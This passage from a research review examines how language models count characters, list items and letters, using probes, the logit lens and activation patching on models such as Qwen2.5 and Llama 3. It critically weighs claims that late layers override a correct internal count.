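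The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activity at the end of each with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended a third string near the shorter length. The heads' outputs also signal the approaching end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. A circuit that a model learns from common kinds of text may therefore also serve unusual requests. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so the replication is not fully independent.

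In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cleaner count improves performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the character count again lies on a spiral curve, and removing its three main directions made line breaks much less accurate. The original model missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced this error to 4.6. Training the model only to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal spiral, without training it on the right answers, reduced the error to 7.3.

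Yet when the researchers copied the improved spiral from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9, so training had evidently changed something else that affected the error. That may be the model's estimate of the line width. The original model's average error was 32.9 characters when it had only one to three earlier lines to go by. Having so few earlier lines makes the intended width harder to infer, but it doesn't make the current line's length harder to count.

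## Lists of repeated items: a running count that loses precision

A language model asked to count the apples in "apple, apple, apple, apple" could keep a running count as it reads or work out the total from the whole list at the end. Small recurrent networks trained on a matching task kept a running count, while two-layer transformers seemed to recompute the count at every step. Large language models have enough layers to do either, at least for short lists.

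Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for a running count in versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models lists of one to nine fruits, with the question either before or after the list.

### Reading the count at each item

The logit lens gave noisy results for numbers, so Hasani and colleagues built CountScope, a tool that uses the model itself to decode its activity. They write a minimal prompt with a placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. Then they copy the activity at one item of a longer list into the placeholder and record the number the model outputs. If the activity at the fifth apple makes the model output "5", that activity carries the number in a form the model can use, which a linear probe could not establish.

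When all nine fruits were the same and the question came first, Qwen2.5 gave the item's position with a probability of about 1 for the first five items, 0.96 for the sixth and 0.84 for the ninth. With nine different fruits, the probability fell to 0.26 for the sixth item and 0.12 or less for the rest. The commas between different fruits still encoded the count, and the eighth comma produced "9" with a probability of 0.90.

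To find out where the count forms, the researchers copied only the layers up to a certain depth and let the model compute the rest. The counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between layers 5 and 16 of 28. The model's average activity also differed between small counts in early layers, but between larger counts only in deeper ones.

In another test, with the question after the list, the researchers set the model's activity at one item at a time to zero. Zeroing the last item lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.95 on average, more than zeroing any other item did. Because zeros are unlike a model's normal activity, they could disrupt more than the count. But when the researchers swapped the whole list's activity between two prompts, the answer tended to match the list the activity came from. Swapping the question's activity had almost no effect.

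### Continuing another list's count

If the model adds one to the previous item's count, it should be possible to make it start from the wrong number. Hasani and colleagues copied the activity at the last k items of a source list into the first k items of a target list. Suppose the source has six apples, the target has five, and k is 2. The first two apples in the target now carry the counts 5 and 6. A running count would continue with 7, 8 and 9 for the remaining three, so the predicted answer is

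N_source + N_target − k = 6 + 5 − 2 = 9.

A model that ignored the copied counts and counted the apples afresh would still answer 5. The researchers scored each test as

score = ½ × (rise in the predicted answer's probability + fall in the original answer's probability),

which is 1 if the model switches completely from the original answer to the predicted one. The table combines the scores for Qwen2.5 with the probabilities in the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*.

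| Question | Items copied (k) | Probability of predicted answer | Probability of original answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Before the list | 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Before the list | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| After the list | 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| After the list | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| After the list | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The score alone can be misleading. Copying one item scored 0.23 because the original answer became less likely, even though the model never gave the predicted answer. This patch may have failed because it did not include a comma. Copying three items made the predicted answer certain but scored lower than copying two. When the source list has exactly three items, the predicted and original answers are the same, so the answer cannot switch.

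Qwen2.5, then, keeps a running count when the question comes first. With the question last and k = 2, the predicted and original answers each had a probability of only 0.10, so the patch disturbed the model's answer without making it continue the source count. A language model processes text from left to right, so in this order it reads the whole list before it reaches the question. Yet without patching, its accuracy on identical items was 92% in both orders. It must have another way to reach the total, perhaps by combining information from the whole list once it reads the question. Qwen2.5 therefore seems to start a running count in response to the question, rather than whenever something repeats.

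The count is also tied to the type of item. In a list with two apples, three oranges and four more apples, CountScope reads 4 from the last apple, not the total of 6. If only a single orange interrupts the apples, the count continues. The code for the numbers is more general across item types. Hasani and colleagues could make the third item in a list act like the sixth by adding the average difference between the activations at those positions. Differences measured on fruits shifted counts of animals as intended 68% of the time.

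Newer models also continue a transplanted count at larger numbers. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, replaced the activity at the last 8 to 12 items of one list with activity from another list and then added more items. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Their prompts put the question before the list, so these results do not show whether the models keep a running count without a question.

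### Counting commas instead of items

In a regular list, a model can get the right answer by counting the commas. When Hasani and colleagues gave every comma the activity of the first one, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical items and 0.97 for different ones. With three identical items, the drop was 0.26, but from six items on it was close to 1.

They also changed the punctuation. With identical fruits and the question first, Qwen2.5 was right 92% of the time with ordinary commas and 100% with none. Its accuracy fell to 14% when some commas were missing, 17% when some were doubled and 8% when other separators replaced some of them. So Qwen2.5 doesn't need commas, but irregular punctuation makes it much less accurate. Llama 3 depends more on commas, since its accuracy fell from 94% to 25% without them. The percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that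 each condition had only a few dozen lists, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful even with so few. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the "@@" marker, the circuit may work but count the wrong thing.

### Whether depth sets the limit

To keep a running count, a transformer needs at least one more layer for each additional item. In Qwen2.5, the nine counts appeared over 11 layers, or about 1.4 layers per additional item. If this rate continued, the model would run out of layers at about 17 items.

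*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) argues that depth explains why models fail on long lists. Qwen2.5 7B, with 28 layers, correctly counted 38% of lists with 11 to 20 items and 13% of those with 21 to 30. Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, correctly counted 100% and 70%. But Llama 3 8B, with only four more layers than Qwen2.5, correctly counted 80% and 49%, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. The models also differ in size and training.

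Changing the separator is a better test because it keeps the model's depth the same. Dai and Fan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually count up to 370 letters separated by commas, but only 42 separated by section signs (§).

Some failures on short lists don't look like a depth limit. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. In one set of lists, Qwen2.5 32B was right every time with 10 items but only 5% of the time with 11. Across all its lists, it was 40 percentage points more accurate with 10, 12 or 14 items than with 11, 13 or 15. If the model had run out of layers for counting, its accuracy would not recover when the list grew by another item. Other models failed differently, and Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave too low a number. When the models were wrong, a linear probe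 at the position of the answer still recovered the right count 85–96% of the time, which points to a failure to read out the count.

### Splitting the list into parts

If a model can count only short lists reliably, one remedy is to split a long list into short parts. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues put a vertical bar after every 6 to 9 items and told the model to write down the count for each part, then add the counts.

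| Model | Method | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Whole list, direct answer | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Split list, written steps | 95% | 61% | 38% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Whole list, direct answer | 80% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Split list, written steps | 84% | 54% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Whole list, direct answer | 100% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
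| Gemma 3 27B | Split list, written steps | 100% | 85% | 55% | 50% |

These open models needed both the bars and the written steps. Telling Llama to count a whole list step by step lowered its accuracy on 11 to 20 items from 80% to 29%, and splitting the list but asking for a direct answer lowered it to 8%. On lists of 91 to 100 items, split into longer parts, using both bars and steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24% to 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 20% to 91%. Written steps alone raised Gemini's to 60%.

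CountScope shows that Qwen2.5's count restarts after each bar. As the model writes the count for a part, attention in layers 19 to 23 goes mostly to the last item and last comma of that part. As the model writes the total, this attention goes to the counts it has already written.

To test this path, Hasani and colleagues took pairs of lists and swapped the activity around one written count. For example, if the parts have 7, 4 and 8 items in one list and 5, 6 and 3 in the other, swapping the middle counts should change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. After such swaps, the model typically gave the new total over 200 times the probability of the original one, but the new total's probability was typically only about 5%. The swapped activity clearly affects the sum, but the model must also use information from elsewhere, such as the layers the researchers left unchanged.

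They suggest that splitting removes any fixed limit on how far a model can count. The accuracies in the table don't support this yet. A list of 11 to 20 items has about two parts, so Qwen2.5's 95% accuracy implies that it gets each part right about 97% of the time. If this also held for six parts, it would be right on about 86% of lists with 41 to 50 items, but it was right on 24%. With more parts, the model must become worse at finding the right part, counting it or adding up the results.

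### How written reasoning helps in long texts

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes one explanation for why this might help, called the construction hypothesis, which is that reasoning forms a count that direct answers lack. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models do use a count when they answer directly, but an imprecise one.

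In one study, models had to count 1 to 20 short records scattered through a passage of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. When models answered directly, their median accuracy on the shortest passages across 12 comparisons was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

When a model answers without reasoning, its attention spreads over most of the records at once. In Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on the records' activity predicted their positions from 1 to 10 with an R² of 0.91, which still leaves a typical error of about 0.8 positions. When Shan and colleagues instead assigned each record to the position whose average activity was closest to its own, they were right 46% of the time. With reasoning, the model writes out the records one by one, and the same method identified the written records' positions 98%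 of the time.

The model also uses this written list. In lists without numbering, the researchers copied the activity at one written record into the record before it. Qwen3-8B then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, compared with none when they copied a record's own activity back into it. The activity encodes both which record the model has just written and how many it has written, so the skips may come from the record's identity rather than the count. In a second test, removing the activity at the original records left Qwen's accuracy on the final count at 97%, while removing the activity in the written reasoning reduced it to 1%.

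Reasoning still fails in long texts because the model has to find every record. If it has a 2% chance of missing each one, it counts five records correctly about 90% of the time, but twenty only about 67% of the time. With five records, the smallest Gemma 4 model's accuracy fell from 100% in the shortest passages to 43% at 20,000 tokens.

### How far current models can count

Most of these experiments use open models from 2024 and 2025, which are weak counters by current standards. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 100% accuracy. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on long rows of identical letters, with tools switched off. They define a model's capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

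| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20–30%, so small differences in the table mean little. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, but newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 5, for example, reached a much lower count than Opus 4.6. The test does not include the flagship models released since, so 627 may not be the highest count that current models can reach.

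Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested in both modes, reasoning left the median capacity unchanged, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. In the text-counting part of *UNICBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 also performed similarly with and without reasoning on most samples. These results seem to contradict those of Shan and colleagues, but their records differed from one another, so a model could write down which one it had reached. With identical letters, a model can write "40 so far", but nothing in the text marks the fortieth letter. The vertical bars in a split list provide such marks. Models can also carry out long tasks when each step has a name. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could follow a chain of about 300 links between words.

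Dai and Fan could not derive the model's number from its visible reasoning in 434 of 697 wrong answers. In many of the others, the model miscopied the letters and then counted the copy.

The failures are too abrupt for Weber's law. GPT-5 was right more than 80% of the time up to 98 letters and less than 20% of the time from 107 letters on. The standard deviation of rounded estimates would have to grow about fivefold to cause that drop, which under scalar variability would take a list of nearly 500 letters. Some errors were also large and identical in size. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Many of these errors remained when Dai and Fan asked for the number in words, so writing the digits is not the only cause. The model may already have lost the hundred in its written reasoning.

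In six open models, a linear readout of the early layers kept rising with the true count past the model's capacity, though more slowly, while a readout of the last layer fell. No readout gave the exact number past that point. This suggests that the models both count imprecisely and fail to carry the count through to their output. But the researchers had fitted the readouts to shorter lists, so the readouts may not work on longer ones.

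A model with a programming tool can leave the counting to a program, provided the program receives the whole list. When Dai and Fan made two models copy the letters into a tool, Gemini 3.7 Flash was reliable up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448, about five times as far as Sonnet 5 can count. Beyond those lengths, copying errors would make the program count the wrong list. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) also found that copying becomes less accurate as texts grow longer and more repetitive. Giving the program direct access to the stored text avoids this problem.

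## Letters and repeated words: late layers that replace the right count

The small language model Llama-3.2-1B answers "8" when asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of 9, 10, 11, 12 or 15 apples. Yet in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) used a linear probe to read the right number from the model's activity almost perfectly. Venkatesh concludes that the model counts correctly and that an MLP block near the output then replaces the count with a fixed wrong answer. Another study from 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about counting letters in words.

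If both studies are right, these errors are readout failures, in which the model has the right count but doesn't output it. The studies show that the wrong answers form in the last few layers, but their evidence that the models had the right count before then is weaker.

### Ten apples, or nine and a banana

Venkatesh tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on three lists of words. One list repeated "apple" ten times, another had nine apples with "banana" in fifth place, and the third had ten different words. Every word was a single token, so the way the models split text cannot explain the errors. Each model always chose its most probable token and gave identical answers in ten runs, so each table entry is a single observation.

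| Model | Ten apples (right: 10) | Ten apples, with commas (10) | Nine apples, one banana (9) | Ten different words (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Two of these entries conflict with other results in the paper. In a later test, commas did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in another, Qwen2.5-7B answered 10 for the list containing the banana.

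The errors depend on what is repeated and how the question is worded, though neither changes the correct count. Llama-3.2-1B also answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but it answered 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, and 9 for ten 7s. For the same ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 8 or 10 depending on how Venkatesh worded the question. Venkatesh infers that the late MLP block responds to the format of a repeated-word list. Each condition had only one prompt, so the correct answers for 1 and 0 could be a coincidence.

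### Inside layer 14

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and the logit lens shows a number as the top prediction only from layer 13. For ten apples, the leading number is 12 when the activity enters layer 14 and is still 12 after that layer's attention step. It becomes 8 after the layer's MLP block and stays there until the output.

So the number that the MLP block displaces is 12, not 10. The lens also shows 12 entering layer 14 for lists of 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15 apples. Venkatesh reasonably takes this as a sign that the block responds to the format instead of counting. But it also means that the lens shows a right count for the block to overwrite only for the list of 12 apples. The number 10 remains among the top five predictions from layer 14 onwards, but so do four others.

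To test whether the block causes the error, Venkatesh set its output to zero. The table also gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, where the wrong answer permanently replaces the right one in the MLP block of layer 26. On this model, Venkatesh also tried a gentler change, replacing the block's output with its average output on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | Llama-3.2-1B, block off | Llama-3.2-3B, block off | Llama-3.2-3B, block's output averaged |
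|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the block never restores the right answer. For 9, 10 and 11 apples, the model still answers 8, so other parts of the network must favour 8 too. For 12 and 15 apples, the model changes from one wrong answer to another, and for 8 apples it changes from the right answer to a wrong one. The block affects the output, but the experiment gives no sign that it was overriding a correct count.

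The evidence from the larger Llama model is stronger. Without the intervention, the model answers 14 for lists of ten to twelve apples. With the averaged output, it is right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for 10, 12 and 15. The average comes from lists that the model tends to get wrong, so it may push the answers towards a particular number, but it could not by itself make them rise from 8 to 14. Something in the model's activity must track the length of the list, at least roughly. The lens results support this, since the number entering layer 26 is 6 for seven apples, 8 for nine, and 10 for ten, eleven and twelve.

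### Count, list length or position

The claim that Llama-3.2-1B knows the right count rests mainly on the probe. Venkatesh trained it on 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 copies of the same word, and tested it on each prompt after training on the other twelve. The probe used the activity at the last token of the prompt. From the first layer on, R² was above 0.99, and at layer 14 it was 0.997. Since the numbers from 3 to 15 have a standard deviation of 3.74, the typical error at layer 14 is

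3.74 × √(1 − 0.997) ≈ 0.2 words,

easily small enough to round to the right number.

But the prompts differ in nothing except how often the word occurs. The number of apples is also the length of the list, and it fixes the position of the last token:

position of last token = c + n,

where n is the number of apples and c is the number of other tokens, which is the same in every prompt. A probe that picked up position would look exactly like a probe that picked up the count.

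The result before the first layer shows how little the probe needs. At that stage the last token has the same vector in all 13 prompts, so the probe can only guess the average of the other twelve counts. Each of its errors is then 13/12 times the distance from the overall average, which gives

R² = 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17.

Venkatesh reports this value. One layer later, R² exceeds 0.99. A model could in principle count matching words in a single layer, but position would also be available by then. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) show in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that models with rotary positions, like these, distinguish absolute positions even though the method encodes only relative ones. One reason is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens divide their attention among more tokens.

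Numbers are also unusually easy to read with a probe when the prompts are nearly identical. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a standard probe read both numbers in a bare addition with at least 96% accuracy when the prompts differed only in those numbers. When it had to generalise to differently worded questions, it correctly read a digit copied from the question only 12–27% of the time.

The diagnosis depends on which quantity the probe picks up. If the activity encodes only position, the model would still have to work out where the list starts and subtract that offset. The probe can learn the offset from its training prompts, where it is constant, but the model may have no circuit for subtracting it. If the activity encodes the length of the list, the model has a number that would answer the question about ten apples, and its "8" is a readout failure. Even then, the model may have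 encoded the list's length without counting apples.

The list with a banana distinguishes these possibilities because it has ten words but only nine apples. All five models fail it when spaces separate the words. This failure is weak evidence about the Llama and Qwen models that also miscount ten apples. But Qwen2.5-3B answers 10 for both lists, which suggests that it got ten apples right because of the length of the list. Moving the banana changed the answer only at three positions near the end of the list.

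The two larger Qwen models answer 0 when every word is "banana", so word identity does affect their answers in some cases. But checking whether any apples are present is easier than leaving one banana out of a total. Venkatesh also found that Qwen2.5-3B's last token gives the banana two to four times as much attention as an apple in 10 of its 36 layers, and treats this as a second readout failure, in which the model detects the banana but does not correct the count. But extra attention to an unusual word does not show that any part of the model has excluded it from the count, and if no part has, the model lacks the circuit for doing so.

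Llama-3.2-3B is again the exception. With commas between the words, it answers correctly for nine apples and a banana, so it can separate the count from the length in that format. It is therefore the most plausible readout failure of the five, though the evidence is a single prompt.

A simple test would be to apply the trained probe to the list with the banana, but Venkatesh does not report doing this. A reading of 9 would suggest that the probe is picking up a count of apples, and a reading of 10 would suggest length or position.

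Dai and Fan come closest to it, in six larger open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They scattered a target item among other items and varied the number of targets and the total length independently. Linear readouts could recover both, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99 for the count and 0.37 to 1.00 for the length, along mostly separate directions. These models therefore encode a count that is not just the list's length. But the readout fitted to lists of identical items did not work on the mixed lists, so a probe like Venkatesh's may well miss the count when it differs from the length.

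The encoded count was also imprecise. A readout fitted to the mixed lists gave the exact number only 19–29% of the time and came within one item 43–86% of the time. The models answered correctly on 10–48% of the lists, and the readout gave the exact number more often than the model in only three of the six models. Most of these errors seem to come from imprecise counts, with some further accuracy lost between the encoded count and the answer.

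The models also did not use the direction from which the count was easiest to read. When Dai and Fan changed the count along this direction at the last token, where Venkatesh placed the probe, the answer almost never changed. When they shifted the count at all the item positions in the middle layers, the answer did change in three models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every 1 they shifted the count.

Other studies of lists have the same confound. Ait Hou and colleagues used lists of varied words but asked how many items each list had, so the count again equaled the list's length. A probe they trained on lists of 3 to 10 items gave about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) avoids the problem by combining six counts of an animal with different numbers of similar animals and different passage lengths.

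Reporting a list's length is no longer hard for small models. *The Position Curse* found that, on lists of up to 20 items, Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 96% with 4 billion.

### Letters inside words

Counting the letters in a word poses another problem, because a language model receives tokens, not letters. It has to learn from its training text how each token is spelled, then add up the letters across the word's tokens.

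Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. They used 10,000 prompts, such as one asking for the number of i's in "distribution", and the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models scored close to 33%, the level of guessing. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, while Llama models spread their answers evenly over the three numbers, and either pattern scores 33% when the right answers are evenly split.

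Datta and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each letter to predict how often that letter occurs. They used three settings, shown here with the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Never in both training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single token | Count within that token | The same token | over 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | The same word | over 80% |
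| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | The same word | below 80% |

The count is hardest to read at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that some information is lost before that token, but that enough reaches it for the model to do far better than 33%. They could also read the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

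These accuracies are not directly comparable with the models' 33%, because the probes also had to recognise words without the letter, and each count was included only if about a thousand words contained the letter that many times. For a letter that rarely occurs twice in a word, such as q, the probe may only have had to detect whether the letter was present, which tests spelling rather than counting.

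### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

To find where the models go wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that each model had answered incorrectly. At each layer they measured

gap = P(answer the model gave) − P(right answer).

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP block of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer by 9, and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the last MLP block, which widened the gap by 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these parts negative circuits because, in their view, the parts suppress a right answer that the model has already computed.

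However, the gap has to end above zero in every one of these prompts, because the researchers chose prompts that the model answered wrongly, and a wrong answer is more probable than the right one at the output. In early layers, the gap is close to zero because the lens gives little probability to any number. The gap must therefore widen somewhere, even in a model that never counted anything. The measurement locates the layers where the wrong answer gains its lead, but showing suppression would require seeing the right answer lose a lead, or at least lose probability that it had gained from the model's count.

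Activation patching provides a second line of evidence. Datta and colleagues paired a prompt with a changed version, for example replacing "apple" with "ada" in a question about the letter a, so that the right answer rose from 1 to 2. They copied activity from the original run into the changed one, and scored how far this restored the original preference:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed),

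where Δ is the logit of the original right answer minus the average logit of its two closest rivals. A score of 1 means full restoration, and a negative score means that the copied activity made things worse.

No attention layer contained a head with a strong and consistent effect. Restorations of less than 5% appeared across many layers, which suggests that the models have no dedicated route that carries letter information to the answer. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B scored between −10% and −15%, which is consistent with suppression. But the researchers kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer to the original prompt. For a model that nearly always answers "1", most of these pairs probably had 1 as the right answer, so they provide little evidence about the prompts on which it fails. The study also doesn't test whether removing the late components would correct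 wrong answers, a test that the suppression account failed in Llama-3.2-1B.

### What separate words in training and testing leave open

A probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which counts. Researchers often check for this with control tasks, which test whether the probe can also learn random labels assigned to each word. Datta and colleagues omitted control tasks because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. This does stop the probe from succeeding by memorising whole words, but it could still learn a rule that also works on new words, such as "long words contain more e's".

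In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules work. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also using separate words for training and testing. In their first set of counting questions, word length alone predicted the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. Length was predictive because they had balanced the answers, and a word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. Datta and colleagues balanced their counts too, so their probes could have used length in the same way.

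Acharya and colleagues compared each probe with the best prediction they could make without a model, using the word's length, the set of letters in it and the letter being counted. The probe beat this baseline in only 2 of 16 models. They rebuilt the questions so that word length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer predicted the answer. On the new questions, the probe beat the baseline in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. So most of the models encode something about letter counts, but the best probe was right only about two thirds of the time.

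A probe could still use two other shortcuts. A new word can end in a token that also occurs in the training words, so the probe may recognise the token rather than its spelling. If the model's activity records how a word is spelled, a probe trained on the letter e can also count the e's even if the model has not. When Acharya and colleagues removed the question and only mentioned the word and the letter, about half of the probe's advantage over the baseline remained, so at least that half does not depend on the model being asked to count.

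On the rebuilt questions, the probes were still 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Part of that gap may reflect practice, because the probes learned from hundreds of examples while the models saw three. The rest is consistent with a readout failure, but a much smaller one than the contrast between 80% and 33% suggests. Since the probes were often wrong too, imprecise counts probably explain more of the errors than a readout failure does.

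### Larger models

Datta and colleagues found no improvement between models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and models of 7 to 9 billion. The larger models gave the same kinds of fixed or random answers, and the wrong answers overtook the right ones in the same late layers. After instruction tuning, the models mostly switched between "1" and "2", and accuracy stayed at around 40%. Acharya and colleagues similarly found that the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy on the rebuilt counting questions was about the same at every model size.

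The result was different for naming a word's last letter. The probe was 42 percentage points more accurate than the answer in the smallest models, but only 1 point more accurate in the largest. Much of this narrowing occurs because the probe was already close to 100%, and a measure that allows for this shows no clear trend. Still, the larger models could give an answer that a probe could already read fairly well in the smaller ones. Their late layers also held more information about the last letter when the prompt asked for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers generally suppress spelling information.

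Letter counting improved in the leading models, although it is unclear how. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 they correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", a question they had been famous for getting wrong. They still made errors on misspelled and invented words, and the paper presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

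## Repairing the output: what fixes work, and whether they transfer

If a model computes the right count but does not output it, a small change near the output should correct its answers. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Gabriel Garcia (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B with the task of counting how many times an animal appears in a short passage. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the correct count, but in a direction that the output weights do not use.

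### Retraining nine rows of output weights

The output weights have one row for each of the model's 151,936 tokens. If h is the vector at the last position after the final layer and e_k is the row for token k, the token's logit is

logit(k) = e_k · h.

The right answers ranged from 1 to 9, so Garcia retrained only the rows for those nine digits. Each row has 4,096 weights, for a total of 36,864 of the model's roughly eight billion. The retraining doesn't change h, so if the new rows pick the right digit for new passages, h must already have contained information about the count.

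The table gives accuracy when the model could choose only among the nine digits, when it could choose any token, and when it wrote freely and the first number in its reply counted as the answer.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Digits only | Any token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention weights adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
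| Probe's reading used as the answer | 98.7% | – | 96.0% |

Guessing among nine digits would give 11%, so the new rows recovered much information that the old ones missed. Yet in free generation the retrained model never answered correctly, and in one test it wrote no digit in its first eight tokens. Garcia argues that repairing the output weights cannot work here because each new token brings a new vector h, and that the fault must therefore extend to earlier layers.

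A simpler explanation may be that the rows that scored 0% in free generation never learned to compete with other tokens. Garcia trained them only to tell the digits apart. A different set, trained to outscore the strongest non-digit token, picked the right digit 60.3% of the time among all tokens. That set should do about as well in free generation, because the first token of a reply is the one with the highest logit, but Garcia gives no free-generation result for it.

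At the end of the prompt, the unrepaired model gave the nine digits a combined probability of at most 1.5%, so it was unlikely to write a digit at all. Multiplying the digits' rows by three, with no training, raised accuracy among all tokens from 0% to 26.5%, matching digits-only accuracy in the same test. In the chat format, where Qwen3-8B can reason before it answers, it was right 91% of the time without any repair, so Garcia repaired its ability to answer immediately.

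The retrained rows picked the correct digit for 92–100% of passages with one or two animals, 31–51% of those with four to eight, and 72% of those with nine. Garcia blames the weak results for four to eight on competition from non-digit tokens, but in this test only digits could compete. The new rows may instead depend on the count's position along a single scale, where 5 has to beat both 4 and 6 but 9 has only 8 next to it.

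The repair does not carry over to other prompts. Rows trained on more varied everyday questions scored 18.0% on the original kind, slightly below the 20.7% for untrained rows. Rows trained on the original kind cut accuracy in the chat format from 91% to about 45%. Retrained for each model, the method raised accuracy from 11% to 58% in Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 92% in Mistral-7B, but only to 31% in the much smaller Pythia-410M. These tests did not all use the same prompts.

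### What near-zero cosines show

In a probe's formula, a·h + b, the vector a gives a direction for the count. Garcia measured its cosine with each number's output row,

cos = (a · e_k) / (|a| |e_k|),

and found an average of 0.016 in absolute value and at most 0.032 at any layer. On this basis, Garcia calls the two geometrically misaligned.

But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines that centre on zero with a standard deviation of

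1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

About one random direction in twenty would exceed 0.032. Garcia ran a similar comparison and found the count directions no better aligned than random ones (p = 0.79). In so many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every output row, so a cosine near chance is normal and not by itself a defect. This is least surprising in the early layers, where the count is easiest to read, because some thirty layers still process the activity before it reaches the output weights.

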